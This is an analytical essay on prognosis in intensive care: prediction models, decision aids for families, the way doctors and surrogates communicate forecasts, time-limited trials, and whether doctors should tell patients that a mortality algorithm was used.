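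Elmer and colleagues suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic expert estimates might give a credible range, which seems a better use of the panel. A range from under 1% to 50% would frustrate a doctor, but it would at least show that the evidence does not settle the question. Expert estimates can reasonably show that a model's predictions differ from specialist opinion, but not that the predictions are correct.

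Goetze and colleagues acknowledge that the deaths of patients whose treatment was withdrawn cannot confirm their model's predictions of a poor outcome.

### Predicting something that can be observed

Schoeffer and colleagues propose that developers predict something they can observe in these cases instead of recovery. A program could show how experts had judged similar patients, or estimate whether experts are likely to disagree. A hospital could then ask for a second opinion or wait for more tests.

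Predicting disagreement looks especially useful. The panel disagreed often enough to give a program plenty of examples to learn from, and researchers could check the predictions by asking new experts. A false alarm would usually take up some time and another specialist's attention. But a prediction of agreement would need more care, because a doctor could easily mistake it for proof that the experts are right.

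*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by a group in Amsterdam, that models how intensive care doctors weigh the reasons for continuing or withdrawing life support and predicts what they would choose. The system covers intensive care in general, not only coma after cardiac arrest.

The researchers first met with doctors from two hospitals to list the criteria that might matter. They then ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options in a series of invented cases and researchers infer from the choices how much each factor counted. Of 75 doctors invited, 36 completed it, including 26 specialists and 10 fellows still training in intensive care. Each judged 25 cases. Thoral and colleagues' supplement gives the question as "Would you continue treatment aimed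 at recovery?" The doctors could answer yes, yes for a one-week trial period, or no.

The model adds up weights for 12 criteria to give one score for continuing and another for a time-limited trial. Withdrawal always scores zero. The predicted share of doctors choosing an option is

e^(score of that option) ÷ the sum of e^(score) for all three options.

The first row below shows the results the published weights give for a 70-year-old with some frailty who is suffering severely and not improving. Before admission, the patient could expect to live another one to five years. The doctors expect mild heart problems, moderate lung problems and slight to moderate neurological disability after intensive care, and the patient might find these acceptable. Each of the other rows changes one fact about this patient.

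| Case | Continue | Time-limited trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Severe neurological disability expected | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Patient is 85 | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| Disabilities most likely unacceptable to the patient | 4% | 21% | 76% |

The patient's values have the largest effect, which is reassuring. Age also has a large effect, even when frailty, earlier life expectancy and expected disabilities stay the same. In this example, being 15 years older raises support for withdrawal more than a severe neurological outlook does. The figure for age is uncertain because the model assumes that each 15-year step has the same effect, which the researchers found was not quite true.

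The method can reveal differences between what doctors say and what they do. In the planning sessions, doctors had suggested that the expected length of stay would influence them, but it had no clear effect on their choices. Frailty influenced fellows' choices more than specialists'. The researchers found no significant difference between the two hospitals, although with so few doctors they could have missed one.

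The model describes these doctors only roughly. Thoral and colleagues call its fit good, but their figures imply that it gave the option a doctor chose a typical probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. They measured this fit on the same choices they had used to build the model. Real decisions also change with the patient's condition, and the invented cases did not name a disease. Four of the researchers have ties to Councyl, the company that developed the technology, so an independent test would be valuable.

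In the finished system, a doctor enters the 12 criteria and sees what percentage of colleagues would choose each option. Colours show which criteria count towards continuing or withdrawing treatment. In the published example, 9% would continue. A doctor who disagrees can see which criterion made the difference and ask whether it deserves that much weight.

The system avoids label indeterminacy because researchers can observe what doctors choose. But the doctor still has to predict and enter the disabilities expected after intensive care, including neurological ones. If that forecast is too pessimistic because past withdrawals of treatment hid earlier mistakes, the result will include that error. The doctor might then take the percentage as independent support for a judgement it partly repeats.

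The system may also pass on doctors' existing habits, including the weight they give to age. Thoral and colleagues warn that it could reinforce majority opinion. They think showing percentages instead of a recommendation reduces this risk. That is plausible when colleagues are evenly divided, but a doctor who sees that 91% of colleagues would not simply continue treatment will probably still feel some pressure.

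The majority of doctors may not share the patient's priorities either. In similar experiments that Thoral and colleagues cite, members of the public were more likely than doctors to choose withdrawal. The researchers recommend testing the model with the public and patients' groups to find such differences. They would need to do this before the system is widely used. Once doctors have seen their colleagues' percentages, they might agree more closely in a later experiment simply because they had followed the majority.

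## Giving a computed prognosis to families

The Amsterdam system shows doctors what their colleagues would choose, but a patient's relatives usually have to help decide too, and they need some idea of what is likely to happen. In *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (2019), Christopher Cox of Duke University and colleagues report the results of giving relatives a computed forecast directly.

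The trial took place in 13 intensive care units at five American hospitals. Its 277 patients had been on a ventilator for at least ten days and could not decide for themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the families to a web-based decision aid or usual care, and both groups then met with the doctors. The researchers mainly tested whether the aid would bring the families' estimates of one-year survival closer to the doctors'.

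### What the families saw

The aid used a formula called ProVent to calculate the patient's chance of living another year. As Cox, Wysham and colleagues (2015) explain in *Development and usability testing of a Web-based decision aid for families*, the formula uses five facts from the patient's tenth day on the ventilator: age, platelet count, whether they need drugs to raise blood pressure, whether they need dialysis, and whether they came in with an injury.

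The program first explained ventilators, the role of a surrogate and how to read a prognosis. Before showing the estimate, it warned relatives that serious information was coming and asked whether they were ready. They had to touch several parts of the screen to continue, so nobody could see a bad prognosis by accident.

Relatives also answered questions about the patient's values, and the program used their answers to suggest a goal: survival by all available means, survival without prolonged life support, or comfort. The relatives could change the suggested goal, and the doctors received a summary to use at the family meeting.

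When 30 people in an intensive care waiting room tried the program on an invented case, most took 15 to 20 minutes, and 28 said they would want to use it for a relative. A pilot of an earlier, printed version suggested that the aid could narrow the gap between families and doctors.

### What the families went on believing

In the full trial, the gap narrowed by 1.7 percentage points more with the aid than without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Judging by the 95% interval, an extra narrowing of more than about eight points is unlikely. Afterwards, the median surrogate put the chance of one-year survival at 86% with the aid and 92.5% without it, which could also be chance. The median estimate was 56% from the formula and 50% from the doctors.

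In *Decision-Making in the ICU* (2019), the palliative care doctor Drew Rosielle reports a more revealing result from the trial's supplements. Surrogates who had used the aid guessed, on average, that the doctors put survival at about 58%, while the other surrogates guessed about 67%. The doctors' actual estimates averaged about 49%. The aid seems to have helped surrogates understand the doctors' opinion somewhat better, but the surrogates' own estimates of survival averaged around 70% in both groups.

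These averages are lower than the medians because many relatives gave figures near 100% while a minority gave very low ones. The average is the fairer test of whether the relatives as a group were too hopeful. About 40% of the patients died within six months, so no more than 60% could have lived a year. On average, the relatives were too optimistic by at least ten points, which is a real error but much smaller than the medians suggest.

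Of the surrogates who used the aid, 82 (43%) also favoured more aggressive treatment than implied by the description they had just given of the patient's wishes. Rosielle concludes that many relatives do not decide by combining a forecast with the patient's values, and blames a system that asks frightened, grieving people to do so.

That may be true of some families, but a relative could respect the patient's values and still want to wait, because treatment that continues now can still be stopped later. The program may also have matched answers to goals badly.

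The trial measured only what the aid added to a meeting with doctors, because surrogates in both groups had these meetings and discussed similar things, and some clinicians may have treated patients in both groups. The aid added very little. Surrogates felt slightly less torn about the decision (0.4 points on a five-point scale), but their distress, the length of hospital stays and the number of deaths did not clearly change. These results do not show that families have no use for a prognosis.

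### Misunderstanding and disagreement

A relative's estimate can differ from the doctor's because the relative misunderstands what the doctor thinks, or because the relative disagrees with it. Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of living a year. The patient's wife believes the doctor would say 50%, and she herself thinks 90%. Of the 70 points between her estimate and the doctor's, 30 are misunderstanding and 40 are disagreement. A clearer explanation would remove the misunderstanding, but she might still disagree.

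Vick and colleagues studied 137 family meetings from Cox's trial, with surveys of the doctor and the surrogate just before and after each one.

| Median estimate of one-year survival | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own | 58% | 60% |
| Surrogate's guess at the doctor's | 75% | 70% |
| Surrogate's own | 90% | 89.5% |
| Doctor's guess at the surrogate's | 80% | 75% |

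The typical surrogate's misunderstanding fell from 22 points to 15, so the meetings did convey some information. But 42.3% of surrogates were still wrong about the doctor's estimate by 20 points or more. Doctors also misjudged the surrogate's estimate by at least 20 points after 40.5% of the meetings.

The researchers also counted how many of 13 recommended behaviours each doctor showed, such as discussing prognosis and checking that the family had understood. Overall, surrogates did not end up with a clearly better understanding when doctors showed more of these behaviours. But among the 78 surrogates who were badly mistaken at first, each additional behaviour was associated with about 1.7 points less misunderstanding. The link is modest and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that a doctor should first find out what the relative thinks the doctor believes.

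### Why relatives give a better number

In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis* (2016), White, Ernecoff and colleagues asked doctors in San Francisco and the relatives acting as patients' surrogates to estimate separately, on a patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the chance that the patient would leave hospital alive. The estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points in 53% of 229 cases. Surrogates were more optimistic than doctors in 43% of all cases and more pessimistic in 10%. The researchers also asked the surrogates to explain the difference.

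The researchers then showed relatives their own answers and asked them to explain. Of the 71 who were more hopeful than the doctor, 34 said staying positive would help the patient or protect themselves, 24 said the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about, and 19 cited religious belief. One relative said of a 63-year-old man that the doctors "don't know his will to live".

Families of patients with severe brain injuries gave similar reasons in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*. Some also said that nobody could be sure what would happen, or that the doctor was probably being cautious. Relatives can trust a doctor and still doubt that anyone can predict the outcome. In San Francisco, the median score for trust in doctors was 19 out of a maximum of 25, so general distrust probably does not explain most of the optimism there.

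Families sometimes have good reason to believe that a patient is unusual. ProVent uses only five facts, and none of them describes how the patient lived before the illness. *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients* (Beil, Moreno and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that sorted intensive care patients aged 80 or over into seven groups by frailty and organ failure. The share who died within 30 days ranged from 3% to 57% across the groups. In one group, made up mostly of people in their nineties with very mild frailty, only 7% died. A daughter who says her father was still digging his garden last month is therefore giving the doctor useful evidence about his frailty.

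Overall, though, the doctors in San Francisco predicted better than the relatives, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.74 respectively. But 66 of the 75 patients who died did so after doctors withdrew life support. Pessimistic forecasts by either group may therefore have been self-fulfilling, which makes the true gap uncertain.

People also tend to interpret bad odds optimistically when the patient is imaginary. Lucas Zier, Douglas White and colleagues asked 80 surrogates what statements about a hypothetical patient meant. The surrogates took "90% chance of surviving" at face value, but their median interpretation of "5% chance of surviving" was 15%, and a quarter put it at 40% or higher.

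The doctor Alex Smith, discussing that experiment in a GeriPal post, objected to treating such optimism as an obstacle to remove. Relatives can know that someone is dying and still hope for survival, and they cannot express both with a single number. Smith worries that attacking this hope could hurt the family and damage their relationship with the staff. If Smith is right, a relative who answers "90%" may be better prepared for a death than the answer suggests.

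But optimism may harm the patient. White, Carson and colleagues (2019), in *A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations*, found that patients whose surrogates were too hopeful spent longer on life support before they died. The hope may not have caused the longer treatment, since families who want every treatment might also be more likely to overestimate the chance of survival. Still, a doctor has good reason to make sure that a family understands the forecast, whether or not they accept it.

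### Wording, ranges, and best and worst cases

A vague answer makes misunderstanding worse. In an online experiment, relatives of people with a chronic lung disease imagined asking an intensive care doctor what was most likely to happen to a loved one. The doctor answered directly, answered indirectly, or turned the conversation to the patient's goals. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* reports that people thought the doctor was more optimistic after either of the last two responses than after the direct answer, but were just as confident that they had understood.

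Talking about goals instead of answering directly also raised the relatives' own estimates of survival. Palliative care training encourages doctors to talk about goals, but a relative who has asked a plain question may take the change of subject as good news. About three-quarters of participants were more hopeful than they thought the doctor was, whether or not the doctor answered directly.

It is less clear whether families should hear a range instead of a single figure. In the experiment with American oncologists, a range of months made the doctors' survival estimates more accurate, but the experiment did not test relatives. Giving a range is more honest when the evidence is weak. But some families treat uncertainty as a reason for hope and may well remember only the longest time they were given, so a doctor would need to say which part of the range is more likely.

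Clinicians can also describe possible futures without giving a probability. In *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) introduced a daily chart at eight American trauma centres for injured patients aged 50 or over. On each morning's round, the team leader describes the best and worst outcomes still plausible, and a colleague writes them on the chart. A star marks the best case. If the patient develops kidney failure, for example, the team moves the star down and writes a new best case, perhaps a nursing home instead of a return to living alone. The chart hangs in or near the patient's room, and staff explain it to the family with the phrases "what we are hoping for" and "what we are worried about".

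A family can then watch the best case get worse over several days instead of hearing all the bad news at one meeting. A nurse said that the idea of a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck) was less of a shock when the chart had mentioned it every day. The format also allows for hope and describes the life a survivor might have, which a probability of survival leaves out.

Staff used the chart for an estimated 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients. Using it took only a minute or two per patient, but busy teams sometimes did not use it, and average weekly use ranged from 45% to 100% across hospitals. Some clinicians worried about frightening families whose relative was doing well. Others at first misunderstood "best case" and wrote that the family would agree to comfort care, which confuses a medical forecast with the doctor's preference.

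Clinicians reported that families understood more, but such reports are unreliable because doctors in Cox's trial often misjudged relatives' beliefs. UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults* describes a better test within the same project, a plan to follow about 4,500 patients and survey 1,500 relatives about the quality of communication.

### Nurses who support the family

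Other trials have changed who talks to the family, and how often, without changing the forecast. In the Swiss FICUS trial, eight intensive care units each trained two or three "family nurses", who met relatives regularly, assessed their needs and arranged conversations with the doctors. Another eight units provided their usual care. Naef, Jeitziner and colleagues (2025) report in *Nurse-Led Family Support Intervention for Families of Critically Ill Patients* that satisfaction among 885 relatives averaged 81.78 out of 100 with family nurses and 79.39 without.

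That is a small gain, less than half of the 5.5 points the researchers had expected. A follow-up, *The FICUS cluster randomized controlled trial of a family support intervention* (2026), found no significant difference in relatives' anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress or family life over the next year. The comparison may have been unfair to the nurses, because patients in their units had needed ventilators more often from the start, and 19.9% died in intensive care, compared with 13.2% in the other units.

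PARTNER, an American trial with 1,420 patients, had a similar result for relatives' mental health. Six months later, their scores for anxiety and depression averaged 11.7 with extra support from the intensive care team and 12.0 without it, on a scale from 0 to 42. But families who had the extra support rated communication as better, and their relatives' stays in intensive care were shorter. More patients in that group also died in the unit, according to The Hospitalist.

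The PARTNER researchers think the support helped relatives choose comfort care when it suited the patient's values. That is plausible and would explain the shorter stays and the extra deaths in the unit. But the figures could be the same if some families gave up on treatment too early. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what the patients would have wanted.

The results are still more encouraging than those of SUPPORT, in which a nurse also talked repeatedly with families but care did not measurably change. *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* (Olszewski, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a new trial of an interactive tool for surrogates combined with more frequent, planned communication. The researchers include Cox and White, who seem to have concluded that a program needs people to support its use.

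### A time-limited trial, step by step

In a time-limited trial, the family and the doctors need to agree only on how long to give full treatment and what to look for at the end, not on a probability. Suppose a 70-year-old woman is on a ventilator with severe pneumonia, and her doctors think she has about a 30% chance of getting home.

1. The doctors ask her son what she would accept. He says she could live with a wheelchair but would hate to depend on a machine for good.
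2. They agree on the treatments to use, including dialysis if her kidneys fail, and on a period long enough for those treatments to work, in this case five days.
3. They write down what would count as improvement, such as needing less oxygen, and what would count as decline, such as the failure of another organ.
4. The team treats her fully and keeps her son informed each day. They meet sooner if something important changes.
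5. On the fifth day they review her progress and decide whether to continue, extend the trial or change to comfort care.

A time-limited trial of treatment lets doctors see how the patient responds, which can improve the forecast. Suppose 30 of 100 similar patients would recover with continued treatment. Within five days, 50 of them improve, and 25 of those go on to recover, while only 5 of the other 50 do. After five days, a patient's chance of recovery is therefore 50% if she has improved and 10% if she hasn't. A son who could not decide at 30% may find it easier at 10%. Beil and colleagues recommend time-limited trials for this reason.

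The drawback is five more days of burdensome treatment, mostly for people who will not recover. Stopping automatically on the last day is also dangerous, because in this example 5 of the 30 patients who could recover had not yet improved. The period has to fit the disease. The late recoveries in Pittsburgh suggest that three days would be too short after a cardiac arrest.

A trial can also fail when staff change shifts. *The ICU Care Plan* describes a written plan that the patient's family and every clinician can consult. One older adult who helped design it said a newly arrived junior doctor could see what the family and staff had agreed and would not "go changing things". The doctors who tested the plan all said they would use it, although one wanted to see evidence of its effects first.

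### Asking before telling

Some people do not want a numerical prognosis. About one in eight of the cancer patients who answered Penn's questionnaire did not say they wanted "all the details". According to *Development and usability testing of Understanding Stroke*, the patients, relatives and clinicians consulted on a decision aid for relatives of people with severe strokes recommended making the numerical prognosis optional because it could cause distress.

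Before giving a prognosis, a doctor can ask what the person already understands, whether they want to discuss what may happen, and whether they would prefer figures or a general description. If they want to discuss it, the doctor should answer directly, because people misread evasive replies. If they don't, the doctor can ask who else should hear the information and offer to return to it later, since people change their minds.

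A surrogate who declines a prognosis is in a harder position than a patient who declines one, because the surrogate still has to decide for somebody else. A surrogate can reasonably refuse a percentage, but still needs to know that the patient may die, or may survive with a disability the patient would have found unacceptable.

Some tools prepare patients for this conversation while they can still take part in it. Kimura, Ruller and colleagues tested one with 25 hospital patients in Ottawa (*Evaluation of a Novel Goals-of-Care Discussion Priming Tool (MyCare)*, 2025). The patients answered questions about what they understood of their illness and what else they wanted to know. They then read about three fictional people and chose the one most like themselves. One of the three valued a longer life most, another valued comfort most, and the third wanted to live longer only with certain abilities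 intact. The patients' doctors received the answers.

The tool took a median of 32 minutes, and 19 of the 25 patients said it helped them understand what mattered most to them. Patients' overall readiness to plan hardly changed (4.11 to 4.20 on a five-point scale). Equal numbers felt more ready and less ready to talk to their doctor about care near the end of life. With so few patients and no comparison group, the study can show only that such a tool is usable, but it suggests that preparation can unsettle some people as well as help others.

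Research on AI has paid little attention to these conversations. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026), in *AI and shared decision-making*, reviewed 78 studies according to their results section, or 66 according to their abstract. Thirty were conceptual papers and only six were experiments. The reviewers excluded another 70 studies of AI-generated risk scores and similar predictions because they included too little about what the prediction would mean for a shared decision. Only six of the included studies involved large language models, although relatives can now ask a chatbot about a patient's chances.

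The review identifies poor communication and neglect of patients' preferences as the main risks of using AI in these decisions. Cox's aid included fairly careful questions about preferences, but the families still did not adopt its forecast, so good design alone is unlikely to be enough.

### Whether the care matched the patient's goals

Most of these trials measured agreement, satisfaction, distress or length of stay. It matters more whether patients received the care they would have wanted, which researchers call goal-concordant care. There is still no good way to measure this, as Halpern remarked, but *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* (Auriemma, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows what an attempt involves.

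Researchers studied 109 patients at three Penn hospitals whose predicted risk of death within six months was at least 50%. They divided each patient's next six months into periods, starting a new one whenever a clinician recorded a conversation about goals. From those notes, they classified the patient's goal as longer life, better function, comfort, or unclear. Other reviewers, who could not see the goals, used the same categories to classify the care the patient received. Care counted as concordant if the two classifications matched.

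| Result | Periods of care |
|---|---|
| Care matched the goal | 198 (50%) |
| Care did not match the goal | 74 (19%) |
| Uncertain | 126 (32%) |

The reviewers agreed on the type of care 95% of the time, so that part of the method worked well. The larger problem was that for 26 patients, nobody had recorded any conversation about goals in the whole period. The true share of care that matched patients' goals could be from 50% to 81%, depending on how the uncertain periods would have turned out.

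Many of these patients are too ill to be asked directly or have died, and their relatives may misremember or want to believe that they chose well. Clinical notes avoid some of that bias, but they contain a clinician's summary of what the patient said. The method also reduces each period to one category, although a patient may want both a longer life and better function, and treatment such as a ventilator can serve either goal.

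Care can match a patient's goals and still be based on a mistake, because people set their goals partly according to the prognosis they hear. If a doctor wrongly tells a woman that her husband has almost no chance of recovery, she may say that he would want comfort care. The team then provides it, he dies, and a reviewer correctly records that his care matched his goals.

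## Telling patients that an algorithm was used

The families in Cox's trial knew that a computer had calculated the forecast, but patients whose doctors used mortality scores to prompt conversations usually did not. In July 2020 Rebecca Robbins of the health news site STAT described how Stanford's hospital, Penn's cancer clinics and a group of cancer clinics near Seattle were using such scores (reprinted in Low (2020), *How AI Is Beginning To Contribute To the End of Life Conversation*). Every project leader she contacted discouraged clinicians from telling patients that an AI system had picked them out.

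Samantha Wang, a hospital doctor at Stanford, got a daily email listing her patients at high risk of dying within a year. One was a man in his forties with a severe viral infection. Wang thought he had about an even chance of doing well a year later, and would not normally have made him a priority for a talk about the end of life. But his name kept appearing, so she asked whether he would go through intensive care and a breathing tube again to gain more time. He said he would.

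The clinicians gave Robbins three main reasons for not telling patients about the algorithm. Wang thought patients would find it devastating to hear that a computer had predicted their death. Nigam Shah, one of the leaders at Stanford, worried that patients would spend most of a half-hour visit asking about the algorithm. Others pointed out that the score was only one of many things a doctor considered. Ravi Parikh, who led the Penn project, had told clinicians not to hold a conversation if the algorithm was their only reason.

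The last reason is weaker than it sounds. Wang had other grounds for talking with her patient, who had been very ill, but she said she decided to do so because of the repeated flags.

Robbins and Brodwin (2020), in *An invisible hand*, found the same silence about other medical AI tools. A doctor in Minnesota whose hospitals used AI to plan discharges told STAT that she would not mention it to patients, just as she wouldn't say an X-ray had decided they could go home. Some hospitals also classed their tools as routine operations, so they saw no need for the consent that research requires. An exception was Parkland Hospital in Dallas, where orthopaedics clinicians explained a tool that predicted death within 48 hours to patients and asked them to agree to its use.

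According to WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022), Stanford let the doctor in charge decide whether to tell a patient that a prediction came from an algorithm. By then the hospital's model had scored more than 11,000 patients, everyone admitted since July 2020, and had flagged over 20% of them.

Some hospitals are more open about AI when patients read its output. UC San Diego Health adds a note to messages drafted with AI's help, according to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Members of the health system's AI committee had debated whether the note was necessary, since doctors use other shortcuts without mentioning them.

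### The tool, the prediction and its reliability

A doctor can tell a patient that the hospital used a tool, what the tool predicted, or how far to trust the prediction, and can share any one of these without the others. The clinicians' fears are mostly about a doctor who announces the tool's use and its prediction together.

Stanford's doctors were giving patients a prognosis without telling them that it came from an algorithm. Their conversation guide suggests saying that the doctor is worried that time may be as short as a year. Stanford's early emails gave doctors patients' names without probabilities, because the project's leaders thought the figures were too inaccurate and too easy to misread, so a doctor could have mentioned the tool but had no number to share. At Parkland, patients were told about the tool before it had made any predictions.

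Reliability is the easiest of the three to leave out. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told WBUR that he would want to know if an algorithm had predicted his death, and that he might react very differently to a doctor's hunch than to a forecast based on 13,000 variables, which he called a "mountain of evidence". But the number of inputs does not show how accurate a model is. In one validation study of Stanford's model, only 60% of flagged patients died within 12 months. A patient who heard only about the 13,000 variables would probably trust the forecast too much.

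### Four arguments for a duty to tell

Many ethicists think doctors have a duty to tell patients when they use machine learning. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, examines four arguments for that duty and rejects them all. The paper covers only tools that inform a doctor's decision, and it leaves open whether telling patients might still be better.

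One argument for telling patients is that they should be able to decide whether to accept a model's risks. Hackers can tamper with its inputs, its accuracy can fall at a new hospital, and it may work worse for some ethnic groups. Hatherley replies that tampering is more likely to be used for insurance fraud than to hurt patients, and that nobody expects doctors to tell patients about their own biases. Above all, a hospital should fix an unreliable model or stop using it, instead of asking patients to accept the risk.

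That is right about faults a hospital can find, but testing does not reveal every fault, especially in forecasts after cardiac arrest. A family that does not know a model was used cannot take the remaining risk into account.

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm make the argument from rights. They hold that patients may refuse to have AI involved in their diagnosis or treatment planning, because people can have reasonable fears about how the technology will change society. Patients can use this right only if they know that AI is involved. Hatherley finds the right far too broad. People also had reasonable fears about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs by controlling treatment, but those fears gave them no right to refuse it. And once machine learning is built into heart monitors and scanners, a hospital would need a second set of machines for patients who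 object.

The practical objection is weaker for mortality scores, since a doctor can form a prognosis without one. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which deals with language models, takes a narrower view of the right itself and argues that autonomy alone doesn't give patients an unrestricted say over the tools a doctor uses to think. Patients have a stronger case if the hospital sends their data to an outside company, or if nobody has tested the model on people like them.

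Under the argument from materiality, doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant for a decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that AI qualifies because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley has several answers:

- Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journals and their last 30 patients, and have no duty to list them. (The comparison is Cohen's.)
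- Patients' reactions cannot settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would still have no duty to disclose their sexuality.
- Experiments have shown that people distrust algorithms, but not that they distrust doctors who use them.
- People often reject algorithms that perform better than humans. This is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient would not do it.

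The last answer works only where someone has shown that the algorithm performs better, and nobody can show that for coma patients whose doctors withdrew treatment. Schoeffer and colleagues' models sometimes gave sharply different predictions for the same patient, and any reasonable wife or husband would want to know about that disagreement before agreeing to stop life support.

The fourth argument is based on autonomy, a person's ability to make their own choices. Models can have values built in. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured treatments that lengthen life over those that improve its quality, and some patients would choose the opposite. Doctors may also be unable to explain an opaque model's result. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that built-in values do little harm if the doctor knows about them and still discusses the options with the patient.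 Telling a patient that an opaque model was used does not make its result easier to explain.

This answer assumes that the doctor actually weighs the prediction. That was doubtful even for some default referrals to palliative care, because doctors rarely cancelled them.

### Disclosure as an excuse

Hatherley also fears that a duty to disclose would let hospitals, doctors and developers escape blame. A hospital could install a poorly tested model, have patients sign a form, and later say that they had accepted the risk. This would shift responsibility to patients, who are the least able to judge the model.

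Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that consent cannot make it acceptable to use a tool without good evidence, because patients cannot assess or correct its faults. They say a hospital must first establish that the tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask which uses call for a patient's choice and which are part of how the hospital runs.

This is a strong argument against accepting disclosure in place of testing, but a weaker one for not telling patients. Not telling them also protects hospitals from blame, because people who don't know about a model cannot complain about it or ask for a review. STAT looked for patients who had found out afterwards that an undisclosed AI model had guided their care, and could not identify any.

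Not telling patients about the algorithm can also damage their trust if they learn about it later. Justin Sanders, a palliative care doctor in Boston, told STAT that patients would eventually find out, partly from articles like the one he was being interviewed for.

### What patients and clinicians want

Surveys suggest that most American adults want to be told when AI is used in their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a finding that 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Sixty per cent would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

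The 60% figure is some evidence against the claim that distrust is limited to the algorithm, although reporting discomfort in a survey is very different from refusing treatment. These questions were also about AI in general, and someone who wants to know that AI read their scan may feel differently about a forecast of their death.

Three of the four seriously ill patients who spoke to STAT, however, did not want to know if an AI tool was advising their doctor. One of them, who had had advanced bowel cancer, said that such statistics would not change how she faced her illness. The fourth patient, Paul Conway, who had received a kidney transplant, insisted that doctors be open about it and had little sympathy for those who feared being asked questions. Four people are too few to show what most patients want, but their answers are a reason not to assume that the survey results apply to the very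 ill.

Larger groups of patients were divided too. Many of the men in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* saw AI as the doctor's tool and thought doctors didn't need to mention it. One compared it to a plumber's tools, but another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* generally wanted to be told about AI before doctors used it, and thought consent mattered most when the stakes were high.

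In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour telling patients that an algorithm was used, while physicians worried that this would overwhelm patients and add to the paperwork.

In 2024 and 2025, researchers interviewed ten physicians and five nurse practitioners in British Columbia specifically about predictions of death. Most thought that patients should give consent. A few wondered why a machine-learning model should need separate consent when older scores do not, and some would ask patients only whether they wanted to hear the result. It is sensible to distinguish consent to the tool from wanting to hear the result, because a patient may accept the first without the second.

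One of these clinicians saw an advantage in telling families about the algorithm. If a family suspected that the doctor wanted the bed for someone else or looked down on their religion, the doctor could reply that the prognosis came from a computer. This might calm a difficult meeting, but it would also let the doctor avoid responsibility for the forecast and leave the family with nobody to question about it.

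### The law in late 2026

American law has no general rule that doctors must tell patients when they use AI. The doctrine of informed consent requires them to disclose what is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that courts have decided few relevant cases. She thinks the doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most situations, though there are exceptions.

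Spector-Bagdady and London report Cohen's suggestion that the duty to tell patients is likely to be strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds for believing that the AI's recommendation is correct. A doctor who relied on an untested coma model would fit that description better than one who got a reminder to talk with a patient.

State law may add to this. Legislators have introduced dozens of bills on AI in health care, including some on disclosure to patients, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. The rules differ from state to state, so a hospital has to check those in its own.

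Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains that it requires disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. That would cover a chatbot, but apparently not a mortality score that only the doctor sees. Hospitals also have separate duties under the Act for systems it classes as high-risk.

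Italy has gone further by requiring clinicians, under Article 7 of its Law 132 of 2025, to tell patients about any use of AI in their care. As described here, the law would require an Italian hospital to mention even a score that only prompted a conversation.

### A framework for deciding when to tell

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu of Stanford argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that telling patients about every tool would overwhelm them, but telling them about none would ignore what many patients want. They proposed that hospitals ask two questions about each tool to decide whether to tell patients about it.

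The first is how great a risk of physical harm remains, given how often the tool errs, how likely staff are to catch the errors and how bad the results could be. The second is whether patients could do anything useful with the information, such as refusing the tool or checking its output. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary, sets out what follows from the answers:

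| | Patients can act on the information | Patients can do little with it |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of physical harm | Ask for consent | Notify |
| Low risk of physical harm | Notify | Neither |

Notifying the patient is enough when, for example, AI has drafted an email. The risk is low, but a patient who knows AI was used may be more likely to question anything odd in it.

When an alert prompts a conversation, the physical risk is low, and patients can decline to talk whether or not they know about the model. On these grounds, a doctor does not have to mention the alert, and Wang's silence was defensible.

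Patients who knew that an algorithm was used could ask who can see the prediction, which may stay in their record. Cohen told WBUR that patients should know this. Patients whom the model has missed, or who have too little data for a score, could also ask for a conversation about end-of-life care themselves. Only a general notice would reach these patients, since no alert prompts their doctor to speak to them. According to the Greenwall Foundation, Mello and colleagues recommend that organisations be open in this way even where doctors say nothing at the bedside.

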